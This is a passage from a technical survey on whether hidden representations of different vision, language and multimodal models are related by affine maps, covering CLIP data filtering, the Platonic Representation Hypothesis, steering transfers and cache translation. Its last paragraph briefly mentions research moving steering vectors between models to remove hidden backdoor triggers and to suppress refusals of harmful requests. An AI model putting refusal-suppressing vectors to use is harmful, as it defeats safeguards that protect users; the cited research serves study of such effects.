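OpenAI's data probably violates the second assumption. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The limit discards many captions on popular subjects such as dogs. Photographs of dogs have captions about dogs, so the chance that a caption is kept depends on the image.

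In an invented example of the effect, 40 of 100 pairs are dog photographs captioned "dog", 40 are cat photographs captioned "cat", and each of the two mismatches occurs 10 times. The table gives the optimal score, without the arbitrary constant, before and after two kinds of filtering.

| Training set | Dog photo, "dog" | Dog photo, "cat" | Cat photo, "dog" | Cat photo, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
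| All pairs | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| Three quarters of "cat" captions removed | 0.16 | −1.22 | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| Four fifths of mismatched pairs removed | 0.64 | −2.35 | −2.35 | 0.64 |

Removing "cat" captions lowers both scores for dog photographs by 0.31 and raises both scores for cat photographs by 0.45. The scores no longer agree up to one constant, so the theorem fails as stated. But the difference between the two captions' scores for any given photograph hasn't changed. Subtracting the score of a reference caption therefore removes the effect, just as subtracting a reference token's logit did in the proof for language models, and gives an affine map. So an affine map doesn't require the second assumption, provided the first one holds and both models reach their optimal scores.

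Filters that score the image and text together violate the first assumption. In the last row of the table, the difference between captions grows from 1.39 to 3.00. A change of temperature could compensate for this if the filter scaled all differences by the same factor, but real filters use a threshold that removes some mismatches and leaves others untouched.

LAION-400M was built with such a filter. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that its creators kept only pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 under OpenAI's CLIP. *T-MARS* (2023) gives a slightly lower threshold and identifies the filtering model as CLIP ViT-B/32, which Gupta and colleagues pair with the model trained on LAION-400M. These two models are therefore not independent, since one was trained only on pairs selected using the other, and this may make them more alike. It can't explain all the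 results, because the rotation also worked for SigLIP and FLAVA.

Other image-text datasets are also commonly filtered by how well each image matches its text. For *PaLI* (2022), Google scored the pairs in its WebLI collection by image-text similarity and kept the top 10% for training.

### How close dot products can come to the optimum

Even when trained on identical data, CLIP-type models usually can't reach the optimal score. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*. The pointwise mutual information of n images and n captions forms an n × n table. If each image has its own distinctive caption, this table can have rank n, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. A table of dot products between d-dimensional vectors, plus a constant, has rank at most d + 1. With 512 dimensions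 and thousands of distinct images, some error is therefore unavoidable, though it need not be large. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat real scores as low-rank approximations of the optimum.

*A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, can't span the range of true pointwise mutual information. A small temperature greatly widens the range of scores, so this limit seems less serious than the one on rank. But a pair that never occurs has a pointwise mutual information of minus infinity, which no temperature can reach.

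Better use of the same vectors could also correct some failures of trained models. CLIP can match an image to a caption whose words are in the wrong order. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a linear map applied to the text vectors made correct captions score notably higher than scrambled ones. The text vectors already contained the information needed to tell the two apart, but CLIP's own score used it poorly.

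The agreement between models therefore can't come from both having reached the same optimum. Both probably capture the strongest patterns in the relation between images and captions and differ in the weaker ones. This would explain why retrieval among a few dozen class names is nearly perfect while text cosines stay well below 1. Gupta and colleagues mainly tested this kind of coarse classification and left detailed retrieval to future work.

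One test used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which were probably trained on the same data. The rotation fitted on images transferred to texts better between these two models than between models trained on different data. This fits the theory, although the two models also share a developer and much of their training procedure.

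## Vision and language models trained separately, and models that fuse them

CLIP-type models learn from pictures paired with captions, and their image and text encoders are trained to represent a picture and its caption similarly. A vision model trained without captions and a language model trained without pictures are not trained to match in this way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from.

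### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models such as DINOv2, which learns from images alone, and the pictures' captions to language models of several sizes. For each picture, they found the ten pictures with the most similar vectors, and they did the same for its caption among the other captions. The score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of the two lists that match. They computed it for every pair of layers and reported the highest value, which rose as the language models got better at predicting text.

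*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a low overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters. On average, about 1.35 of the ten neighbours match, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

Neighbour overlap is measured without fitting a map. It can be high when there is no affine relation and low when there is an affine relation. Two invented examples, with one neighbour per point, show both cases.

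| Source points | Target points | Neighbour overlap | R² of the best affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of a rectangle 1 wide and 2 high | The same corners, with the width stretched to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 on a line | 0, 1, 20, 21, 10, 11 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the stretch changes each corner's nearest neighbour from the corner beside it to the one above or below it. In the second row, every point keeps its nearest neighbour, but two of the pairs swap places.

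In real hidden states, an input's eleventh-nearest neighbour is typically only a few percent farther away than its tenth in squared distance, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A linear map that stretches some directions slightly more than others can therefore change the list of ten nearest neighbours.

Overlap is also a poor measure of how well images and texts can be matched. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared CLIP with DINOv2 and a separately trained text model on two collections of captioned photographs. The separate models had the higher overlap, above 0.3. Yet CLIP's vectors match pictures to captions without any map, while the separate models' vectors need a fitted map to put them in common coordinates.

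### Calibrating scores against shuffled captions

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can score higher on some similarity measures even if they have nothing in common.

The first reason is width, because CKA rises with the number of entries even when the vectors are unrelated. For n pairs of independent random vectors with d entries each, it averages about d/(d + n). With 1,024 pairs, this is 0.43 for vectors of 768 entries and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. Real hidden states vary mainly in far fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it isn't zero. The second reason is depth, because a vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 form 768 pairs of layers, and the highest score among them will be high partly by luck.

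Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeating the whole measurement on mismatched data.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. Using the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and take the highest again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and find the threshold τ that at most 5% of the results exceed.
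4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a perfect score stays at 1. Neighbour overlap barely changes, because its chance level is about 10/1,023 whatever the width.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using Huh and colleagues' set-up. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability. The Procrustes row covers only the pairs that include DINOv2.

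| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, agreement about neighbours still grows with ability, but the growth in overall similarity mostly disappears. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which inputs are near each other. But even after calibration, all 204 pairs were significantly more similar than shuffled ones on both global and local scores.

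The Procrustes row is the most relevant to affine maps because it measures the error that remains after the best rotation. It gives only weak evidence that a rotation fits better as language models improve, and it can't show whether a general affine map does. The calculation also fits and scores the rotation on the same 1,024 inputs.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can create a false trend. The layers with the highest chance score set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that agree best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, which reverses the order. For the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, at mid-depth or at the end, calibration didn't change the trend's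 direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Their explanation does not account for why calibration removes the trend in unbiased CKA in Gröger and colleagues' results. Unbiased CKA averages zero on shuffled pairs at any width, and Shi and colleagues' formula implies that it varies little around zero, so calibration should have little effect on it.

Distances give clearer evidence against a rotation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) counted a shared neighbour fully only if both models placed it at a similar relative distance. Tightening this requirement lowered the agreement and weakened its growth with model size. A rotation can therefore describe the relation only roughly, but a general affine map remains possible.

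You et al. also report convergence at a global scale. They linked all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and found that the trees of better models shared more links. However, such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that these links make up about 88% of the shared ones, so the result mostly repeats the finding about neighbours.

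### From a thousand pictures to millions

A picture's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it in a set of only 1,024 pictures. Koepke and colleagues searched much larger collections for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions.

| Collection searched | Overlap of 1 neighbour | Overlap of 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs from the web | 0.001 | 0.008 |

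In a large collection, the vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, keeping it at 1% of the total. The two models' neighbours therefore correspond in broad category but not in fine detail.

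Some decline is expected, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among millions lie much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Zhou and colleagues' retrieval accuracy between languages also fell when they searched more sentences. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the collapse.

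If a vision model and a language model were related by an exact rotation, they would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size. The collapse rules out anything close to such a rotation. It doesn't rule out a general affine map, which can reorder close neighbours, and Koepke and colleagues fitted no maps. Still, the most natural reading is that a map from pictures to text would find the right kind of caption but often miss the exact one. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) illustrates this distinction with a brown dog chasing a red ball and a brown dog chasing a blue one.

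In a second experiment, Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They then compared a vision model and a language model by correlating their distances between all pairs of inputs. The correlation was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of each model but 0.55 with all directions, so the models disagreed more in the weaker directions. Two vision models from different families reached about 0.82. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions isn't the main cause of the remaining gap.

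Herbst and colleagues found the shared part to be somewhat larger, about 100 dimensions out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in their language models. They used neighbour overlap among 1,024 pairs, a coarse test. By either estimate, most of a language model's dimensions seem to have no counterpart in a vision model, and an affine map can't add information that is missing from its source.

The two groups disagree about whether better language models still overlap more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the original trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues found that the correlation between overlap and scores on the MMLU exam depends on the captions. It was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions, 0.66 with detailed human descriptions, and 0.59 when they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their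 length. Scores on mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with overlap. This makes sense if overlap reflects knowledge of what things are like, which a vision model can also learn.

### Comparing models by their effect on outputs

All these tests compare where inputs lie in each model's space. Murphy and Brostow, whose work on language models of different families came up earlier, compare how changes to a hidden state affect the output. Their method uses the Jacobian, the matrix J of rates at which the last hidden state changes when an earlier one changes slightly. They average it over many texts, adding up the effects on the current token and all later ones. If u is the row of the output head for some word, the word's direction at the earlier layer is

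v = Jᵀu.

Adding a small vector δ to the hidden state then changes the word's score by about v·δ, apart from the final normalisation.

This product doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. Suppose an invertible matrix M re-expresses the hidden states, and the next layers compensate. Then δ becomes Mδ and v becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀv, the same rule as for probes, and the two changes cancel. The angle between two words' directions does depend on M, unless M is a rotation with a uniform scale. To compare words in a way that no choice of M affects, Murphy and Brostow bring in the covariance Σ of the hidden states:

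vᵀΣw, for words with directions v and w.

M changes Σ to MΣMᵀ, and every M in the expression cancels. The expression equals the covariance between the two words' linearised scores across texts.

They computed CKA from the angles between word directions for 207 pairs of language models from different families, and it averaged 0.78 in late layers. It was 0.64 for the output heads alone, 0.57 for trained output heads with randomly reset layers, and 0.002 for shuffled words. With the covariance-weighted measure, CKA was 0.91, and it fell to 0.54 when they replaced the trained layers' Jacobians with those of random layers. The agreement therefore depends on what the layers have learned as well as on similar output heads.

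### Steering vision models with words

To test whether the agreement extends to images, Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on the directions of some words and steered with the directions of others. They first moved directions from four language models into Qwen3-VL 2B, which answers questions about pictures and represents each image patch as a vector. They added the rotated difference "elephant minus dog" to the patch vectors of a photograph of a dog.

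In another test, the picture showed a dog on each side, and steering changed only one half. Qwen3-VL named the new animal or object in that half 92% of the time, compared with 90% for a real photograph of it and 0.05% without steering. The table shows tests on whole images and includes two other kinds of model. SDXL generates images from text, and the 19 ImageNet classifiers learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without seeing any text.

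| Steered model and measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers: rise in the class score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models steered from the classifiers: rise in the word score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

Rotations fitted on shuffled words had almost no effect in any of these settings. Rotations of GloVe word vectors, which reflect only how words occur together in text, worked 51% of the time in Qwen3-VL and 43% in SDXL. Much, but not all, of the effect could therefore come from these co-occurrence statistics.

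Murphy and Brostow also checked whether the added vector merely makes Qwen3-VL say the new word. With unrelated, grey or blank images, adding the same vector produced the word 26–38% of the time, so part of the effect doesn't depend on the picture. But when questions asked about the object's attributes without naming it, the steered answers fitted the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering.

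The Qwen3-VL result is weak evidence about separately trained models, because Qwen3-VL learned from images and text together. Its visual word directions also start from a language model's output head and pass back through the whole network. The patch vectors, averaged over captioned images, had no detectable similarity to language-model states. Maps fitted on them steered successfully 41% of the time, compared with 80% for maps fitted on the word directions of the same 512 words. The SDXL test doesn't involve a vision encoder, because the vectors enter through CLIP's text encoders.

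The relation is much weaker in the ImageNet classifiers, which are the cleanest case. A rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the class by about 20, but it is only 23% of the rise produced by the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of the rise also appears in closely related classes. The steered class gained more than any of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

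The rotation achieves 84% of the effect of the best linear map here, and Murphy and Brostow conclude that nearly everything a linear map can transfer is rotational. However, they fitted both maps on fewer than 600 class names, and the hidden states often have more entries than that. Having so few anchors handicaps a general linear map more than a rotation. In their language-model tests, which used 6,000 words, rescaling separate directions clearly helped.

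The method also failed for DINOv2, the vision model used for much of the neighbour evidence. DINOv2 has no output head, and with an added linear classifier its directions agreed with language models less than those of random layers did. For the ImageNet classifiers, maps fitted on ordinary hidden states steered at least as well as the rotated word directions, reaching 26% and 44% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The output-based measure therefore isn't generally a better basis for translation.

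### Feeding images into a language model

Developers can enable a language model to use images by training a connector, called a projector, between it and a vision encoder, without finding an existing match between the two models. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors. The projector converts each into a vector as wide as the language model's token vectors, and the language model processes the results alongside the text. In the simplest version, training updates only the projector, and both large models stay frozen.

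The projector can be a single linear layer. Koepke and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Jack Merullo and others used one to connect frozen vision encoders to frozen language models. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), most later models instead use a small nonlinear network, which consistently improves results on a wide range of tasks.

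A linear layer is enough when the encoder already represents the needed information linearly, and the language model's own nonlinear layers can do some of the remaining processing. A deeper projector can compute combinations of features that the encoder left separate. If it performs better, though, the reason may be its extra parameters rather than a nonlinear relation between the two spaces. A linear projector's success doesn't confirm the affine hypothesis either, because developers train projectors on captions and answers. This is the task-loss matching of Csiszárik and colleagues, and a projector trained this way can succeed with vectors unlike those of any text.

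The vectors are quite unlike those of text. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied image, video and audio tokens inside frozen language models, mainly Vicuna 7B. They found that tokens of one modality point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and that text tokens form a different cone that stays separate through all the layers. CLIP-type models have a comparable modality gap.

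Image tokens also have much larger norms than text tokens. This holds throughout the network when the projector was trained on a single task, and mainly in the early layers when it was trained on several. Text tokens change direction sharply in the first layers, while image tokens change direction slowly throughout the network. The image tokens' large norms probably explain part of this slow change, as with the overly large states that norm calibration corrects.

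Separate cones don't rule out an affine relation, because the offset can absorb a constant difference in direction. Within the language model, image and text tokens also became more similar during the projector's training and from the early to the middle layers. Models whose image and text tokens were more similar did better on their tasks and described fewer objects that weren't in the picture.

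Shukor and Cord add that images and text activate much the same weights. They selected the weights that mattered most for each dataset and compared the selections. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images, and 0.65 between one of these sets and plain captions. Some of that overlap is automatic, because the selection also depends on each weight's size, which is the same for every input.

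Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Dominance of Text Space*, argue that the relation is one-sided. In their "text space as anchor" hypothesis, the language model's space is rigid, and a good projector fits visual features into it without distorting it. Training the projector further on a particular task can damage this fit, so they penalise changes that disturb the geometry of the text vectors. On eight tasks with images and three language benchmarks, this penalty preserved language ability and reduced descriptions of absent objects better than standard fine-tuning.

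The benchmark results support the remedy more than the hypothesis. A projector isn't used when the input is only text, so a loss of language ability must come from changes to the language model's own weights. Shukor and Cord also found that visual and text vectors occupy separate cones, which suggests that visual features can be useful without lying among the text vectors.

### Emotion directions in vision-language models

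If a language model processes both images and text, a direction found using one type of input might also work on the other. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* In three vision-language models of about 8 billion parameters, they computed a vector for each emotion from stories, and others from photographs of faces and synthetic images.

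Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either vector to a face's image tokens shifted the model's reading of the face by a similar amount. Adding random directions had almost no effect. In Qwen3-VL, the vectors changed the emotion the model named in 47% of images, and the gender it named in only 2%.

Xing and colleagues then used a rotation to move the vectors from Ministral 3 to Qwen3-VL. They fitted the rotation on hidden states for either 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs or 3,000 neutral faces, without using any emotion vectors.

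| Vectors added to Qwen3-VL | Average cosine with its own vectors | Rise in the emotion's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 1 | 4.96 |
| Ministral's, rotation from neutral faces | 0.70 | 4.11 |
| Ministral's, rotation from ImageNet | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| Ministral's, without a rotation | about 0 | about 0 |

This is good evidence for a shared linear structure, because the anchors were unrelated to the concepts tested. Neutral faces worked better than general photographs, just as Gorbett and Jana's maps worked better when the anchors resembled the task's texts. The rotations fitted on images also moved Ministral's text-derived vectors successfully, although the cosines were only 0.18 to 0.29.

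Xing and colleagues also averaged the aligned emotion vectors of the three models and mapped them into Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Neither model had contributed to the average, but the mapped vectors steered both.

### Fused models and text-only models

Few experiments have directly tested a map between the hidden states of a vision-language model and those of a text-only one. If the language model stays frozen during multimodal training, the fused model's hidden states on text without images are identical to the original's, so the identity is a perfect map. A map needs testing only for image tokens, or when multimodal training has changed the language model's weights.

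Murphy and Brostow's test in Qwen3-VL is the closest to a test of affine translation with images, but it transfers word directions rather than whole hidden states. For text, their comparison of language models includes Gemma 3, whose versions with at least 4 billion parameters also accept images. Gemma's word directions agreed slightly less with those of other model families, with CKA of 0.66 to 0.71. Gemma was also a worse source of directions for steering Qwen3-VL. Steering succeeded 91% of the time on average with directions from the three text-only models and 87% across all four models, which implies about 75% for Gemma.

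Image training may not be why Gemma 3 4B did badly in Kim and colleagues' tests. The unusual scale of Gemma's hidden states could also explain the failure, and Mistral 7B, a text-only model, failed almost as badly. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between text-only Llama 3.1 8B and multimodal Gemma 3 12B transferred most probes successfully, so multimodal training doesn't prevent a useful affine map on text.

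A cleaner experiment would compare a language model with a later version of itself whose weights have been changed by training on images. Researchers could fit a map between the two on text and then apply it to image tokens. If the translated image tokens still worked in the original model, the map would hold for more than text.

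## Affine maps compared with nonlinear adapters across architectures

If an affine map explains only half the variance of a target model's hidden states, the relation may have a nonlinear part, or the source's states may lack the information needed to predict the rest. Fitting a more flexible map to the same two models can help distinguish these cases. Among the Goldfish language models, which share one design, a rotation beat a small network at retrieval. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined two language models of different designs. Its nonlinear adapter predicted hidden states only slightly better than an affine map did, but in one direction the joined model answered far more questions correctly with the nonlinear adapter.

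### A recurrent model joined to a transformer

In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier token. RWKV is a recurrent model, which summarises the tokens so far in a state of fixed size. Kotama and colleagues ran the first layers of a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model, converted the hidden states once, and ran the remaining layers of a Pythia transformer of similar size. They also tested the reverse order, with Pythia's layers first.

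The models are a favourable case for translation because they are well matched apart from their architecture. Both have 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional hidden states, use the same tokenizer, and were trained on the same English corpus before further training on different sets of instructions.

The adapter has an encoder and a decoder for each model, each with linear layers and one nonlinear block. It is trained to restore each model's own states and to encode the same token similarly in both models. It is not trained directly on translation, which means passing one model's encoding to the other model's decoder. When restoring a model's own states, the adapter explained only 70–71% of their variance, so part of its error doesn't come from differences between the models.

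### Three affine controls

Kotama and colleagues fitted affine maps for three purposes:

1. **Imitating the adapter.** The best affine copy of the trained adapter explained 86.6% of the variance of its output from RWKV to Pythia and 88.0% in the other direction. The adapter is therefore mostly, but not entirely, affine.
2. **Predicting the target's states.** Ridge regression, fitted separately at five layers, reached an average R² of 0.487 into Pythia and 0.535 into RWKV. On the same held-out states, the adapter reached 0.558 and 0.576.
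3. **Replacing the adapter.** They put an affine map into the joined model and had it answer multiple-choice science questions.

The table gives accuracy on one of the two question sets, SciQ, where guessing scores about 25%. On their own, RWKV scores 67.0% and Pythia 81.0%.

| Layers run by the first model | RWKV → Pythia, adapter | RWKV → Pythia, affine | Pythia → RWKV, adapter | Pythia → RWKV, affine |
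|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.9% | 47.5% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| 9 | 67.7% | 49.1% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| 17 | 54.5% | 35.9% | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| 25 | 51.1% | 42.7% | 69.9% | 68.2% |

The affine map does as well as the nonlinear adapter when translating from Pythia to RWKV. In the other direction, its margin over guessing is between one third and two thirds smaller than the adapter's, although its R² is 87% of the adapter's. The pattern is the same on the other question set.

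Kotama and colleagues don't explain the difference between directions. Pythia's layers may depend on a few unusual states that least squares reproduces badly. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found that in three of four small transformers, including a Pythia model, the first token of every text had the longest vector in the middle layer. An affine map has to produce these outliers with the same matrix it uses for ordinary tokens, while a nonlinear adapter can treat them separately. Measuring the error on first tokens alone would test this explanation.

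A good R² doesn't guarantee that the receiving model can use the translated states. Kotama and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by P. Zhang and J. Xin in which a linear map between small Pythia models reached an R² of 0.883. But replacing the receiving model's states with the translated ones made that model worse at multi-step reasoning questions.

In another experiment, Kotama and colleagues switched off the nonlinear blocks of the trained adapter. R² fell below zero in both directions, and accuracy fell by 11 to 40 points. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that joining the models requires nonlinearity, because the adapter's other layers had learned to work with those blocks. The blocks must also have performed much of the adapter's linear computation, since an affine map can imitate the adapter so closely.

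From Pythia to RWKV, the text used for fitting mattered more than nonlinearity. Kotama and colleagues compared the adapter, which was trained only on Alpaca instructions, with affine maps fitted to Wikipedia text. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 5 layers of Pythia and 27 of RWKV had a perplexity (the exponential of the next-token loss, where lower is better) of 45.0 with the adapter and 21.7 with the affine map, compared with 11.3 for RWKV alone. On Alpaca text, the two maps were nearly equal, at 3.85 and 3.86. From RWKV to Pythia, the affine maps did no better than the adapter on Wikipedia, even though they were fitted to Wikipedia text, which is the better evidence that a least-squares map cannot capture something in this direction.

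### Too few anchors can look like nonlinearity

The gain in R² is harder to interpret because the adapter learned from about 232,000 tokens, while Kotama and colleagues fitted each affine map for this comparison on 50,400. An affine map between these models has 4,097 parameters for every target coordinate, and estimating them from limited data adds error.

Suppose the true relation is affine plus random noise, and the noise limits even the best map to an R² of 0.6. With n independent anchors and p normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error of ordinary least squares on new data is about 1 + p/(n − p − 1) times the noise variance. For p = 4,096, this gives the following values.

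| Anchors | Expected R² on new inputs |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | −1.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 50,000 | 0.56 |
| 250,000 | 0.59 |

With 10,000 anchors, a network that overfits less could easily beat least squares here, although the relation has no curvature for it to find.

If the same formula holds for Kotama and colleagues' results, unlimited anchors would raise the affine map's R² from 0.487 to about 0.53 into Pythia, and from 0.535 to about 0.57 into RWKV. That would remove more than half of the adapter's lead into Pythia and nearly all of it into RWKV. These are upper estimates, since the ridge penalty already prevents some overfitting, and tokens from the same text aren't independent.

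The comparison also puts the adapter at a disadvantage. One adapter serves all 32 layers, while each layer has its own affine map, and only the affine maps were fitted directly to the translation task. A nonlinear map built for one pair of layers might therefore do better. Plotting R² against the number of anchors for both the affine and nonlinear maps would show whether a gap between them comes from too few anchors or from curvature, because only a gap caused by too few anchors shrinks as anchors are added.

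### Five models and 128 anchors

Overfitting also affects comparisons between rotations and unrestricted linear maps. Gabriel and colleagues compared the two on four transformers of 1 to 2 billion parameters and Mamba, a state-space model that, like RWKV, compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state. They gave all five models 160 short texts and averaged each text's token vectors. In each of five rounds, they fitted the maps on 128 texts and tested retrieval among the other 32. They repeated the test on a second set of texts.

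To put all the models in one space, they reduced each model's vectors to their 100 main directions and applied generalised Procrustes analysis. This method rotates each model's vectors towards the average of all five models, recomputes the average, and repeats until the result stops changing. For comparison, they fitted a separate least-squares map for each ordered pair of models. Guessing would score 0.03.

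| Layer | Rotations into a shared space | Separate linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, first set | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Last layer, second set | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| A quarter to three quarters of the way through, first set | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 |

The rotations' lead at the last layer doesn't show that the models are related by rotations. With 128 anchors and at least 1,536 dimensions, the linear maps can fit every anchor exactly, including the noise. The rotations also benefited from using only 100 directions and from a shared average that draws on five models. Ridge regression on the same 100 directions would be a fairer comparison.

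In the middle layers, the linear maps outperform rotations despite overfitting, which is stronger evidence that a rotation isn't enough there. But this may be because of how Gabriel and colleagues averaged tokens. In the four transformers, 98–99.8% of the variance there lay in two directions. If one token's vector is enormous, its share of the average depends on the number of tokens in the text, so the averages could differ mainly by text length. Mamba's variance was not concentrated this way.

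Mamba's results also show why fitting a map helps. The transformers shared fewer nearest neighbours with Mamba than with one another, yet the most accurate of the separate linear maps, at 0.97, connected Mamba and one of the transformers. The architectures therefore seem to arrange texts differently but keep much of the same information in linear form.

The shared space worked poorly for some unfamiliar kinds of text. In searches among only ten candidates, accuracy was 0.90 for commands and lists, neither of which Gabriel and colleagues had used for fitting, but 0.30 for mathematical expressions. Accuracy was also low for code and languages other than English until Gabriel and colleagues added examples to the fit, which raised it from 0.45 to 0.84. Someone who saw only the 0.45 might have concluded that code needs a nonlinear map.

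### Translating a key–value cache

When a transformer processes a token, every layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value. For each later token, the model uses the key to compute a weight for the earlier token, then adds in the earlier token's value scaled by that weight. The model stores these vectors in a key–value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. If one model's cache could be translated into another's, the second model could continue a text that only the first had processed.

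*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (Dery, Yahav and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear map with a multi-layer transformer that translates the cache through a shared space. The test uses two 200-million-parameter models that differ only in their random starting weights. The table shows the next-token loss on the rest of the text.

| Cache for the start of the text | First model | Second model |
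|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 3.089 | 3.117 |
| The other model's, unchanged | 4.941 | 3.967 |
| Linear map | 3.090 | 3.110 |
| Smallest nonlinear translator | 3.076 | 3.110 |
| Largest nonlinear translator | 3.056 | 3.076 |

The linear map does as well as the original cache. Dery and colleagues caution that it first expands the cache to 8 or 24 times its size, and that their translator does better with fewer parameters. But the expansion adds no flexibility, because a linear map into a larger space followed by a linear map out of it is still multiplication by one matrix of the original size. This explains why expanding 24 times worked no better than expanding 8 times. The reported parameter counts imply that the keys of all layers together have 2,048 entries, so after training, two matrices of about 4 million numbers each, one for keys and one for values, could do the whole conversion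 in one direction.

The nonlinear translator gives a lower loss than the target's own cache. A perfect translation would only match that cache's loss, so the extra improvement must come from computation that the translator adds. Dery and colleagues also found, with other models, that sending a model's cache into the shared space and back could improve that model. When they also required translated caches to resemble the target's real ones, the loss rose from 3.406 to as much as 3.626 in one direction. The translator's flexibility therefore improved predictions without making the translation more faithful. They also worked with models that differed in size or language, but tested the linear map only on this closely matched pair.

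*Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small network on the same squared error as ridge regression, so both methods are fitted only to predict the target's cache accurately. It compares them on four pairs of models from the Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. The network was slightly worse where ridge regression already worked, but where ridge regression failed, the network raised the share of accuracy retained on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, by 24 to 37 points. All four pairs then retained more than 90%.

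This gain is large, but some of it may not come from the adapter's nonlinearity. For the failing pairs, the ridge map's R² for keys was far below zero on the HellaSwag texts, so it predicted the keys much less accurately than their mean would. The map had failed to generalize from the texts used to fit it. Refitting it on texts like those in HellaSwag, or with a larger ridge penalty, would show how much of the gain requires a nonlinear map.

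### What a nonlinear map costs when moving a direction

Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to move steering vectors between language models, with affine maps as a control. According to Kotama and colleagues, Oozeer's group worked mostly with smaller and larger models of one series. The group used the moved vectors to remove hidden triggers for bad behaviour and to stop models refusing harmful requests. Oozeer's choice of a nonlinear map doesn't show that moving the vectors requires one. Bello and colleagues used an affine map to move a vector that suppresses refusals between two sizes of Gemma.

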